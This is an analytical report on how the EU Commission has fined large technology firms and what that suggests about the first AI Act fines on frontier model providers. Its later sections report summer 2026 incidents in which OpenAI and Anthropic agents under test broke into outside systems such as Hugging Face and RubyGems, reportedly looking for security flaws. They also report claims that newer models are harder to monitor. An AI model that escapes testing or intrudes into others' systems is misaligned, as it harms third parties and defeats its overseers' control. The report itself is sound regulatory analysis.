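The Commission has usually fined large technology firms far less than the law allows. Its fines under the Digital Markets Act have been between 1 and 2 percent of the cap, and its fines on two online marketplaces for poor risk management were perhaps 6 or 7 percent of the cap. Most of the firms changed something, but they often did so before the fine, or afterwards to avoid daily penalties.

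### The Commission's fines of 2025 and 2026

The table compares each fine with the highest fine the Commission could have imposed. The shares for Temu and AliExpress are estimates based on the turnover of their parent companies, PDD and Alibaba. X doesn't publish its turnover.

| Firm and law | Opened | Decided | Fine | Share of cap | What the firm changed | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
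| Apple, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500m | 1.4% | Loosened its rules on links to outside offers in 2025; new fees from October 2026 | Filed |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200m | 1.3% | Offered less personalised ads from November 2024; revised the offer in January 2026 | Filed |
| Google, competition law (advertising technology) | June 2021 | September 2025 | €2.95bn | 9% | Offered technical changes but refused a break-up | Announced |
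| X, Digital Services Act | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120m | Unknown | Submitted a plan on advertising transparency and data for researchers | Filed |
| Temu, Digital Services Act | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200m | 6% | Says it has improved its risk assessment | Undecided in May 2026 |
| AliExpress, Digital Services Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550m | 7% | Had to submit a plan by October 2026 | Planned |
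| Google Search, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | €460m | 1.3% | Began testing new layouts before the decision | Under consideration |
| Google Play, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | €430m | 1.2% | Changed its terms for app developers before the decision | Under consideration |

In its decision on Apple, the European Commission called the fine proportionate partly because it was only about 0.14 percent of Apple's turnover. It classed the breach as serious but treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating factor. The Commission gave Google's search unit the same discount in July 2026, more than two years after the unit's duties began, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It also took the early stage of enforcement into account for AliExpress, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The first providers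 found in breach of the AI Act can therefore expect some leniency, but they shouldn't expect to escape a fine altogether, because the Commission rejected Apple's argument that it should not be fined under a new law.

The Commission didn't use a formula to set Apple's and Meta's fines. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Brussels vs Big Tech* points out that Meta's breach was shorter than Apple's and had more mitigating factors, yet its fine was almost as large relative to turnover, at 0.13 percent. If the Commission sets fines on model providers in the same way, those fines will be equally hard to predict.

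The Commission has sometimes been less restrained. In 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion for requiring phone makers that used Android to install its search engine and browser. The fine was about 4.4 percent of Alphabet's turnover in the previous year, above the AI Act's 3 percent cap for model providers. But the Commission multiplies competition fines by the number of years an infringement lasts, and the Android infringement had lasted since 2011, whereas a frontier model may be on sale for only a year or two.

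### What the same rates would mean for a model provider

Applying these rates to frontier providers' turnover gives a rough idea of how large a first fine might be. The next table uses Alphabet's 2025 turnover and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates of 2026 turnover used to calculate the caps in the previous section.

| Fine as a share of turnover | Firm with €10bn | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
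|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13%, as for Meta and Google Search | €13m | €40m | €60m | €460m |
| 0.4%, as for Temu and AliExpress | €40m | €120m | €190m | €1.4bn |
| 0.9%, as for Google's advertising technology | €90m | €280m | €420m | €3.2bn |

These figures may be too high, because the AI Act's cap is lower than the caps in those laws. If the Commission instead imposed the same share of the cap, the firm with €10 billion in turnover would pay about €4 million, €20 million or €27 million.

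The middle row is probably the best guide for a serious safety breach, because the marketplace cases also concerned risk management. A fine of €40 million would easily exceed the €8 million a year that the firm in the earlier example might save on paperwork, but it would be less than a third of the €125 million it might gain by releasing a model 18 days early. The early release would therefore be profitable even if a fine were certain.

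### How long the cases took

The Commission took 13 months from the formal opening to the fine for Apple and Meta, 19 for Temu, about two years for X, 28 months for AliExpress and for Google's two Digital Markets Act cases, and just over four years for Google's advertising technology. The AI Act's procedure most resembles those of the platform laws, so it is reasonable to expect its cases to take one to two and a half years. Work before the formal opening adds to that time. The Commission sent Temu its first request for information four months before the formal opening.

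The newer laws seem to be faster than competition law. The law firm Houthoff's *Google fined* puts the time to a final decision in the Android competition case at five years. One reason for the difference is that the Commission doesn't have to prove economic harm under the Digital Markets Act. It wouldn't have to prove that a model had hurt anyone under the AI Act either, but it would have to show that a provider's tests or safeguards were inadequate, which may take longer than examining Apple's contracts.

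Court challenges take longer still. Google lost its appeal in the Android case in July 2026, eight years after the fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026). The lower court had reduced the amount by only 5 percent. The General Court alone took about 32 months to rule on Apple's challenge to its designation as a "gatekeeper", a platform subject to the Digital Markets Act. At that pace, its ruling on Apple's €500 million fine would come in early 2028.

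EU courts have annulled some large fines, including €997 million on Qualcomm and €1.06 billion on Intel in 2022, and €1.49 billion on Google in 2024. All three rulings depended partly on the Commission's economic or factual analysis, and the Commission would face similar challenges in a dispute over whether a model's evaluation was good enough.

### Whether the firms changed their conduct

Apple changed its rules on links to outside offers shortly before the Commission's 60-day deadline in June 2025, and said it did so "to avoid punitive daily fines", according to the BBC's *Apple hits back against 'unprecedented' €500m EU fine*. The daily maximum for Apple was about €49 million, so the daily fines could have added up to more than the original €500 million fine by the eleventh day. The Commission can't threaten daily fines for a breach of the AI Act's duties on models.

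Apple changed its terms again in August 2026 and presented the new terms as resolving its disagreements with the Commission (Apple, 2026). The new terms replace a fee per installation with a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store, and Apple will take 15 percent when an app in its store links users to an outside offer. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes Apple as accompanying each concession with new terms that helped it keep its market position. The Commission welcomed the latest change and said it would monitor how Apple carried it out. Enforcement changed Apple's conduct, but only after more than two years, and Apple still earns money from the transactions at issue.

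An earlier and much larger fine had not led Apple to adopt lawful terms. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion under competition law for preventing music services from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Nearly all of that was a lump sum added for deterrence, because the Commission's usual method would have produced only about €40 million. Apple responded with new terms for music services, but a year later the Commission found that those terms broke the Digital Markets Act as well.

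The investigation changed Meta's conduct more than the fine did. Meta had made users choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. The law firm Steptoe notes that the breach for which the Commission fined Meta ended in November 2024, when Meta introduced a free option with ads that were less personalised. That was four months after the preliminary findings and five months before the fine. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) says that Meta then made only minor changes under the threat of daily penalties. The European Commission was more positive about Meta's next offer. Its *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes the offer as the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

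Google is the clearest example of a repeat offender. The Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In 2026 the Commission again found that Google favoured its own services, including shopping, though under a different law and for a later period. According to PPC Land, Google had reported no further changes to its compliance measures after March 2024, despite ten meetings with the Commission. By the time of the 2026 decisions, Google was testing new search layouts, which the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) partly credits as "substantial progress towards compliance". Google's EU competition fines now total €10.38 billion, according to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*, but that is less than a tenth of Alphabet's net profit for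 2025.

The fines may have had some effect on Google, since nobody knows how much further it would have gone without them. The Commission's decisions also help competitors sue. PPC Land mentions a £950 million damages judgment in Stockholm for Klarna's price-comparison business over the shopping case, more than twice the latest fine for Google's search results.

X's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a firm has complied. After being fined, X submitted a plan, and a board of national regulators worried that some of the measures were insufficient. The Commission asked for clarifications and accepted the plan in July 2026. X is still contesting the fine in court, with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

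The fastest change came without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them permanently. The rewards were new and easy for TikTok to give up, and an AI provider would probably defend a flagship model much harder. Still, the case supports the view that threatening a product early can achieve more than fining the company later.

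### Fines under the GDPR

The table covers the three largest fines that national authorities have imposed under the GDPR, and Italy's fine on OpenAI.

| Firm and issue | Opened | Decided | Fine | Share of cap | What the firm changed | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2bn | 27% | Continued the transfers under a new EU–US agreement | Filed |
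| Amazon, targeted advertising | 2018 (complaint) | July 2021 | €746m | 6% | Not established | Fine annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530m | 9% (estimate) | Pointed to safeguards that it had already begun to introduce | Filed |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT and personal data | March 2023 | December 2024 | €15m | At most 75% | Added privacy notices and an age check in April 2023 | Fine annulled in March 2026 |

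Meta's fine is unusually close to the cap because other regulators intervened. Ireland's authority had not wanted to fine Meta, but the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities settle disputes, ordered it to. The Board set the starting point for calculating the fine at between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. No comparable body can make the Commission impose a fine under the AI Act.

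The order to stop the transfers could have hurt Meta more than the fine did. Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it lost its legal basis for the transfers. It avoided this because the EU and the United States concluded their new agreement before the deadline. The fine therefore did little to change what Meta did next.

Italy's fine on OpenAI is the closest precedent for a fine on a frontier provider. The Italian authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to check users' ages. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had made its main changes three years earlier, so that the authority would lift its temporary block on ChatGPT.

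Fines can fail entirely when a firm has little to lose in Europe. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €90 million for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had ignored its order. The leading model providers have European customers and offices, so they could hardly ignore European regulators, but a foreign developer that only publishes open weights might.

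### Research on GDPR enforcement and on peers

Few studies follow firms fined under the GDPR, so there is little evidence on whether those firms behave better afterwards. There is more evidence on how firms respond to the threat of enforcement. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside companies' tools, such as advertising and analytics software. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number of these tools fell by 15 percent for users in the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted for advertising tools, the category that regulators examined most closely.

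Websites may have feared large fines, seen few of them, and relaxed except where regulators kept looking. The timing fits this explanation, but the study can't prove it, since websites may also have removed tools in haste and restored them once they had found a lawful way to use them. The AI Office could face the same pattern, because providers prepared for August 2026 without knowing how strict it would be and may adjust once they know.

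A campaign by the privacy group noyb suggests that specific threats can produce partial compliance. In 2021 it sent more than 500 companies draft complaints about their cookie banners, with instructions for fixing the violations within a month. The companies corrected 42 percent of the violations, but 82 percent of the companies left at least one in place. The campaign had no control group, and noyb checked the results itself.

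The best evidence on whether fining one firm deters others comes from pollution enforcement. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined reacted almost as strongly as the one that had, so nearly all of the drop came from the regulator's improved reputation for strictness. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

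Frontier providers should be at least as attentive to fines on one another as paper mills were, because there are only a few of them and they all face the same regulator. However, the mills had to regularly measure and report their discharges against numerical limits, so violations were easy to see. A fine showed the other mills that the regulator would act on violations it already knew about. The AI Office, by contrast, would first have to discover that a provider's evaluation was poor.

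Firms may also learn from fines without becoming more afraid of them. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed 233 American firms. Only 42 percent could identify a specific severe penalty in their own industry, but 63 percent said they had taken some action after hearing about a case against another firm. Most were already trying to comply, and the news mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors would not get away with doing less. A first fine might have a similar effect on AI providers that already test their models.

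### Share prices

Economists measure how investors react to a fine by comparing a firm's share price around the announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta (2013), in *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation*, found that firms lost close to 3 percent of their value on average after a surprise inspection and more than 3 percent after a decision against them. The fines explained only a minor part of the loss, most of which probably came from investors expecting lower profits once the firms stopped breaking the law.

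This mechanism would be weaker for a provider that had released a model too early. A cartel's members lose future income when the cartel ends, but a provider keeps the customers it won with its early release. Investors would lower their valuation of the provider mainly if they expected the Commission to delay or restrict later models.

A GDPR fine can also cost shareholders more than the amount of the fine. In an event study of listed companies, Ford and colleagues (2021) found an average loss of about 1 percent of market value within three days of the announcement. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $10 billion, but the average comes mostly from much smaller firms, and investors in the largest technology companies are used to news of EU fines.

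How much reputational damage adds to a fine depends on who the misconduct harms. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined penalties that British regulators imposed on financial firms. Reputational losses were almost nine times the fine on average, but firms suffered them only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. Many breaches of the AI Act's safety duties would endanger third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, while the provider's customers would still get the product they wanted. Business customers might still worry about a weakly protected model, because they don't want an AI agent to break into their own systems.

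### Certainty, severity and the difference between people and firms

Research on individual offenders fairly consistently finds that the chance of getting caught deters more than the length of the sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review based largely on studies of policing and imprisonment. Those findings may not apply well to companies. Many street offenders are young, act on impulse and know little about the penalties, whereas a frontier provider has lawyers who can read Article 101 and estimate a fine. On that view, the size of the penalty should influence a firm more than it influences a street offender.

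The few studies of companies give this view limited support. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared how likely and how severe the managers of 410 Australian nursing homes thought punishment would be with inspectors' ratings of the homes. It found some evidence that homes complied better when their managers thought detection was more likely, but none that they complied better when managers expected harsher punishment. A nursing home is small enough for one manager to control most of what happens, so it resembles an individual more than OpenAI does.

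Large firms also break rules without weighing the fine against the gain. Microsoft had promised the Commission to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, but in 2011 an update stopped showing the choice to about 15 million people. Microsoft blamed a technical error and paid a €561 million fine in 2013. There was no calculation for a higher cap to change, but the prospect of a large fine can persuade a firm to spend more on checking that it keeps its promises.

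The broadest evidence on companies comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), which combines the results of 58 studies of corporate offending, including environmental and workplace safety violations. Laws alone and punishment alone had little reliable effect. Regular inspections seemed to help when regulators combined them with advice or education, and mixing several approaches produced the most consistent results. The studies differ widely in their methods and none concerns AI developers, so the review can't show how much a particular fine would achieve.

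The Commission's plan to start with technical dialogue and keep fines in reserve fits these findings, provided it also checks models regularly by requesting information and running its own evaluations.

### How well the comparison holds for safety duties

Most of these cases concerned commercial practices that the firm had written down and used for months or years. Apple set out its terms for developers in contracts, and Meta showed users a choice between paying and accepting personalised ads. The Commission could therefore describe what was wrong and order the firm to stop. Its decision against Apple also banned any conduct with "the same or equivalent object or effect", which made it harder for Apple to replace one restriction with another.

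When Apple changes its terms, even belatedly, app developers benefit for years. The AI Act's safety duties, however, apply afresh to each new model. An order to run a particular cyberattack test might be sensible for a model released in January but useless for its successor in June. By the time a regulator orders an evaluation of an old model, the provider has already gained most of what it wanted. Fines for safety breaches therefore have to work mostly by influencing the next release.

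The two marketplace cases are the closest parallels. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services every year. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal products. An independent organisation bought goods on the site for the Commission, and many of the chargers and baby toys failed safety tests.

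The AI Office could build a similar case against a provider that had used only standard benchmarks and ignored its model's particular abilities. Its experts would test the model themselves and compare the results with the provider's report. Testing a model would be harder than testing a charger, for which safety standards already exist. The Commission also took until May 2026 to fine Temu for an assessment made in 2024, and an AI provider might replace its model twice in that time.

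In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments that settled parts of the Commission's investigation. Jahangir reports that the Commission later found that these commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. It then fined AliExpress over its wider risk management. A model provider that offers vague commitments under Article 93 might therefore gain time but little protection from a later fine.

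Repeated duties let a regulator compare what a firm reports each time. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says that the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. If it confirms the breach, this history will make it hard for Meta to argue that it didn't know about the problem. But the case had been open for more than two and a half years when the Commission published these findings, and the possibility of a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover had evidently not made Meta fix the problem sooner.

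Model providers may be easier to influence than Apple or Google in one respect. Those firms were defending practices that brought in revenue every day, and complying meant permanently giving up some of it. A provider that runs a proper evaluation loses a few days or weeks and can then sell the same model, unless the results are bad. A modest fine could be enough to make providers run tests that fit into the release schedule. It is much less likely to make a provider withhold a capability its competitors already sell, even if the tests show that it should.

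## How likely a fine is: staff, evidence, politics and the first months of enforcement

By 6 December 2026, four months after gaining the power to fine model providers, the Commission had not fined any or opened formal proceedings against them. It had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing its first two cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. If those cases take as long as cases under the EU's platform laws, the first fine will come in 2028 or 2029.

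A provider pays a fine only if the AI Office learns of the breach, the Commission decides to pursue it, the evidence is good enough, and the courts uphold the decision. If the chance of passing each step is 60 percent, the overall chance of a fine is about 13 percent.

### Staff and money

In July 2026, Stan put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff that month, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández gives a slightly higher figure for safety staff in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

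About 70 people enforce the rules on models, and they also have other work because the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many AI products. If the 38 safety staff divided their time equally among Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, each company would get about five people. One contested investigation could easily occupy that many for two years. Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore make fines for the other companies less likely until those cases end.

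The Office will probably grow. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports an expected increase of about 40 people in the safety and compliance units, which would bring them to roughly 110. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

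Even with money for posts, the Office may not be able to fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. At the time, the Office was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser.

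A small staff doesn't rule out a fine. Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline with a small staff, and the AI Office can choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Those providers should expect much closer attention than the average company on the Office's list.

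### Outside evaluators and the scientific panel

The Office relies on outside contractors for much of its technical expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 12 hours in 2025.

One contractor, the research organisation FAR.AI, leads a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which previously helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, is developing evaluations of what it calls sociotechnical risks.

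The scientific panel, which can alert the Office to a dangerous model, has 60 independent experts. The European Commission appointed them for renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel gives the Office access to people it could never afford to hire, but they advise part-time and can't run an investigation for it. The pool of experts is also small. Adam Gleave, for example, both heads FAR.AI and sits on the panel.

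The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may be the most useful partner on cyber risks. According to Cornelißen, as of 10 September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Most regulators get later and more limited access to the products they supervise. However, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it, and a provider can presumably withdraw access it gave voluntarily.

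### Complaints and whistleblowers

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three ways to report a suspected breach. Anyone can complain about an AI product that the Office supervises, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool.

Only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports. Complainants have to identify themselves on the other two routes (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). The Office promises confidentiality, but the details of a complaint could still reveal who wrote it, so a small software company that depends on OpenAI's models may not want to complain about OpenAI.

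Whistleblowers are probably the Office's best chance of discovering a skipped or falsified evaluation. The Commission's whistleblower tool opened in late November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The staff who know most about a frontier model mostly work in California, where EU rules against retaliation would be hard to enforce. Still, several current and former employees of AI companies have publicly criticised their employers' safety practices in 2026, so some would presumably be willing to report anonymously.

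### What providers declare about themselves

For most of the safety duties, the Office relies first on what the provider tells it. The provider calculates how much computation it used to train a model and notifies the Office if the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. It also chooses and runs its own evaluations, and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Office can check this information by evaluating a model itself, but its present staff can do so for only a few models.

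In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computation use and evaluation results.

Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate this dependence. OpenAI reported its models' July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. The parliamentarian Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a blog post, but that was true at most of Parliament. OpenAI filed no report on an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers claimed the agents had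 looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

OpenAI may have been within its rights, since the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. But that ambiguity makes detection harder, because a provider that reads "serious incident" narrowly won't report doubtful cases, and the Office can't correct that reading in cases it never hears about.

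It can be hard to establish even whether a company has reported an incident. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on a third incident, which involved a German-language website. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission's spokesman refused to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

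Breaches are much easier to detect for the training summary, because providers have to publish it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many providers had published only cursory information or nothing at all by August 2026, a year after the duty began. The Commission responded with a letter. Since anyone can see this breach, the chance of discovery is close to 100 percent, and the chance of a fine depends almost entirely on whether the Commission wants to impose one.

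### The Commission's steps from August to December 2026

The Commission's formal and public steps towards model providers have been:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Companies concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests for information | Some developers of the most advanced models, and more than 30 companies about copyright |
| 11 September | Public warning that the Commission could restrict or recall models | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic |
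| By 14 October | Requests about the summer's incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Further questions about the incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January | OpenAI and Anthropic |

The August requests went out three weeks after the Commission's powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the Office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and says the requests were based on the assumption that companies had used the previous year to prepare. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

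She did not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. This gives providers a reason to talk, since cooperation spared some of them a formal request, and a wrong answer to such a request can lead to a fine.

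According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer one of these requests gets a second, and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Article 101 would let the Commission fine the company for ignoring the first request. If Euractiv is right about the Commission's practice, a company can miss the first deadline with almost no risk of a fine.

The Commission's tone changed in September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. He had also warned companies to state precisely in their incident reports what measures they planned to take.

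In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over this. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office first relied on documents that the companies provided voluntarily, then sent formal requests when it found these insufficient. This follows the Commission's announced approach of using its formal powers only when dialogue falls short. It also shows that good relations with the Office protect a provider only temporarily.

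In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

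If the Commission opens a case by January, it will have moved about as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms' main duties under that law began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, that December. A case may not end in a fine. TikTok ended one of its cases by committing to give up the rewards in its app, and the AI Act also lets the Commission accept commitments.

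### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market", and both companies' agents got out during tests. According to Constantin, lawyers have argued since October that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents.

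The Act's wording supports the companies. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening research, and made no exception for research that goes wrong. The duties in Article 55 also fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as a firm that places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A developer that has not yet released a model is arguably not its provider. Courts read penalties narrowly, so any real doubt about this should help the companies.

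*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, however, that Commission officials think the exemption stops applying once an escaping agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, since it doesn't matter to outsiders whether the model that broke into their systems was on sale. It is harder to defend as a reading of the text, because Article 2(8) depends on when the activity took place and doesn't mention its effects.

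The last sentence of Article 2(8) helps the Commission somewhat, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

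The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little to apply to. Similarly, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Lawmakers evidently expected some duties to apply before release.

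The companies could answer that a model's development continues after release. The Commission's guidelines treat all later training as part of the same lifecycle, so the word "development" would still have meaning even if the exemption covered the whole period before release. That answer is less convincing for notification, which, under the guidelines, should happen during training.

The dispute may matter less because some of the models were probably already on the market. Stan describes one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's flagship. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model among those in Anthropic's incidents. If a model was available in the EU during the test, the exemption no longer covered it, and its provider also had to manage the risks of using it internally.

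The guidelines could weaken the defence even for an unreleased version. They count every version from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a company testing a new version of a model it already sold in the EU would have placed that model on the market before the test. Providers benefit from the same reading when they claim the extension to August 2027, so they would find it awkward to reject it here. But a provider whose base model reached the market before August 2025 could still use both the defence and the extension, because the extension would spare it all the duties until then.

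The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong for models that were on sale and weak for a completely new model that the developer had never released. A court would probably reach the same result by considering each model separately, without accepting the officials' theory about effects.

### The dates of the incidents

Timing is a second obstacle, because the power to fine began on 2 August and a court would very likely annul a fine for a breach that had ended before then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, by Faisal's account.

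The Commission would have to find a breach that continued into August or began later. It could argue that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate on 2 August because the company had not yet dealt with the weaknesses the incidents revealed. This argument is stronger the longer the company took to repair its safeguards. Bloomberg's sources seem to have a similar argument in mind, since they describe the possible offence as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

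A missing incident report might be easier to punish. If the RubyGems incident was serious enough to report, OpenAI's duty to report it continued after 2 August, and OpenAI had still not reported it in mid-September. An incomplete or misleading answer to the October or November questions would be even easier to punish, because it wouldn't matter whether the original test was exempt.

A first fine may therefore punish poor paperwork about an incident rather than the incident itself. That would still encourage providers to answer honestly and report promptly, but it would do less to make them build better test environments. A lawyer could reasonably tell an AI company that its testing carries little risk of a fine as long as the company is open with the Commission afterwards.

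### Pressure from the United States

The leading providers are mostly American, and the US government objects to EU fines on American companies. When the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Such threats are credible. In December 2025, shortly after the fine on X, the US government imposed entry bans on four campaigners and on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act.

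Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure delays decisions. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was holding back its decision on X while it negotiated with Washington over trade. The Commission fined X five months later. In September 2025 it postponed its fine on Google's advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns, according to Reuters. It announced the fine four days after the planned date, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

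The evidence that pressure makes decisions milder is weaker. The Commission argued in 2023 that Google would probably have to sell part of its advertising business, but its 2025 decision let Google propose a remedy first. Trade politics may have contributed, but so may legal caution, because a forced sale is hard to defend in court. The small fines on Apple and Meta could also reflect pressure, but the Commission justified them by saying the law was new.

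None of these threats stopped the Commission from imposing a fine. It fined Google in September 2025, X that December and Google again in July 2026, each time knowing that Washington would object. If cases against AI model providers follow the same pattern, US pressure may delay fines and perhaps reduce them, but providers can't count on it to prevent them.

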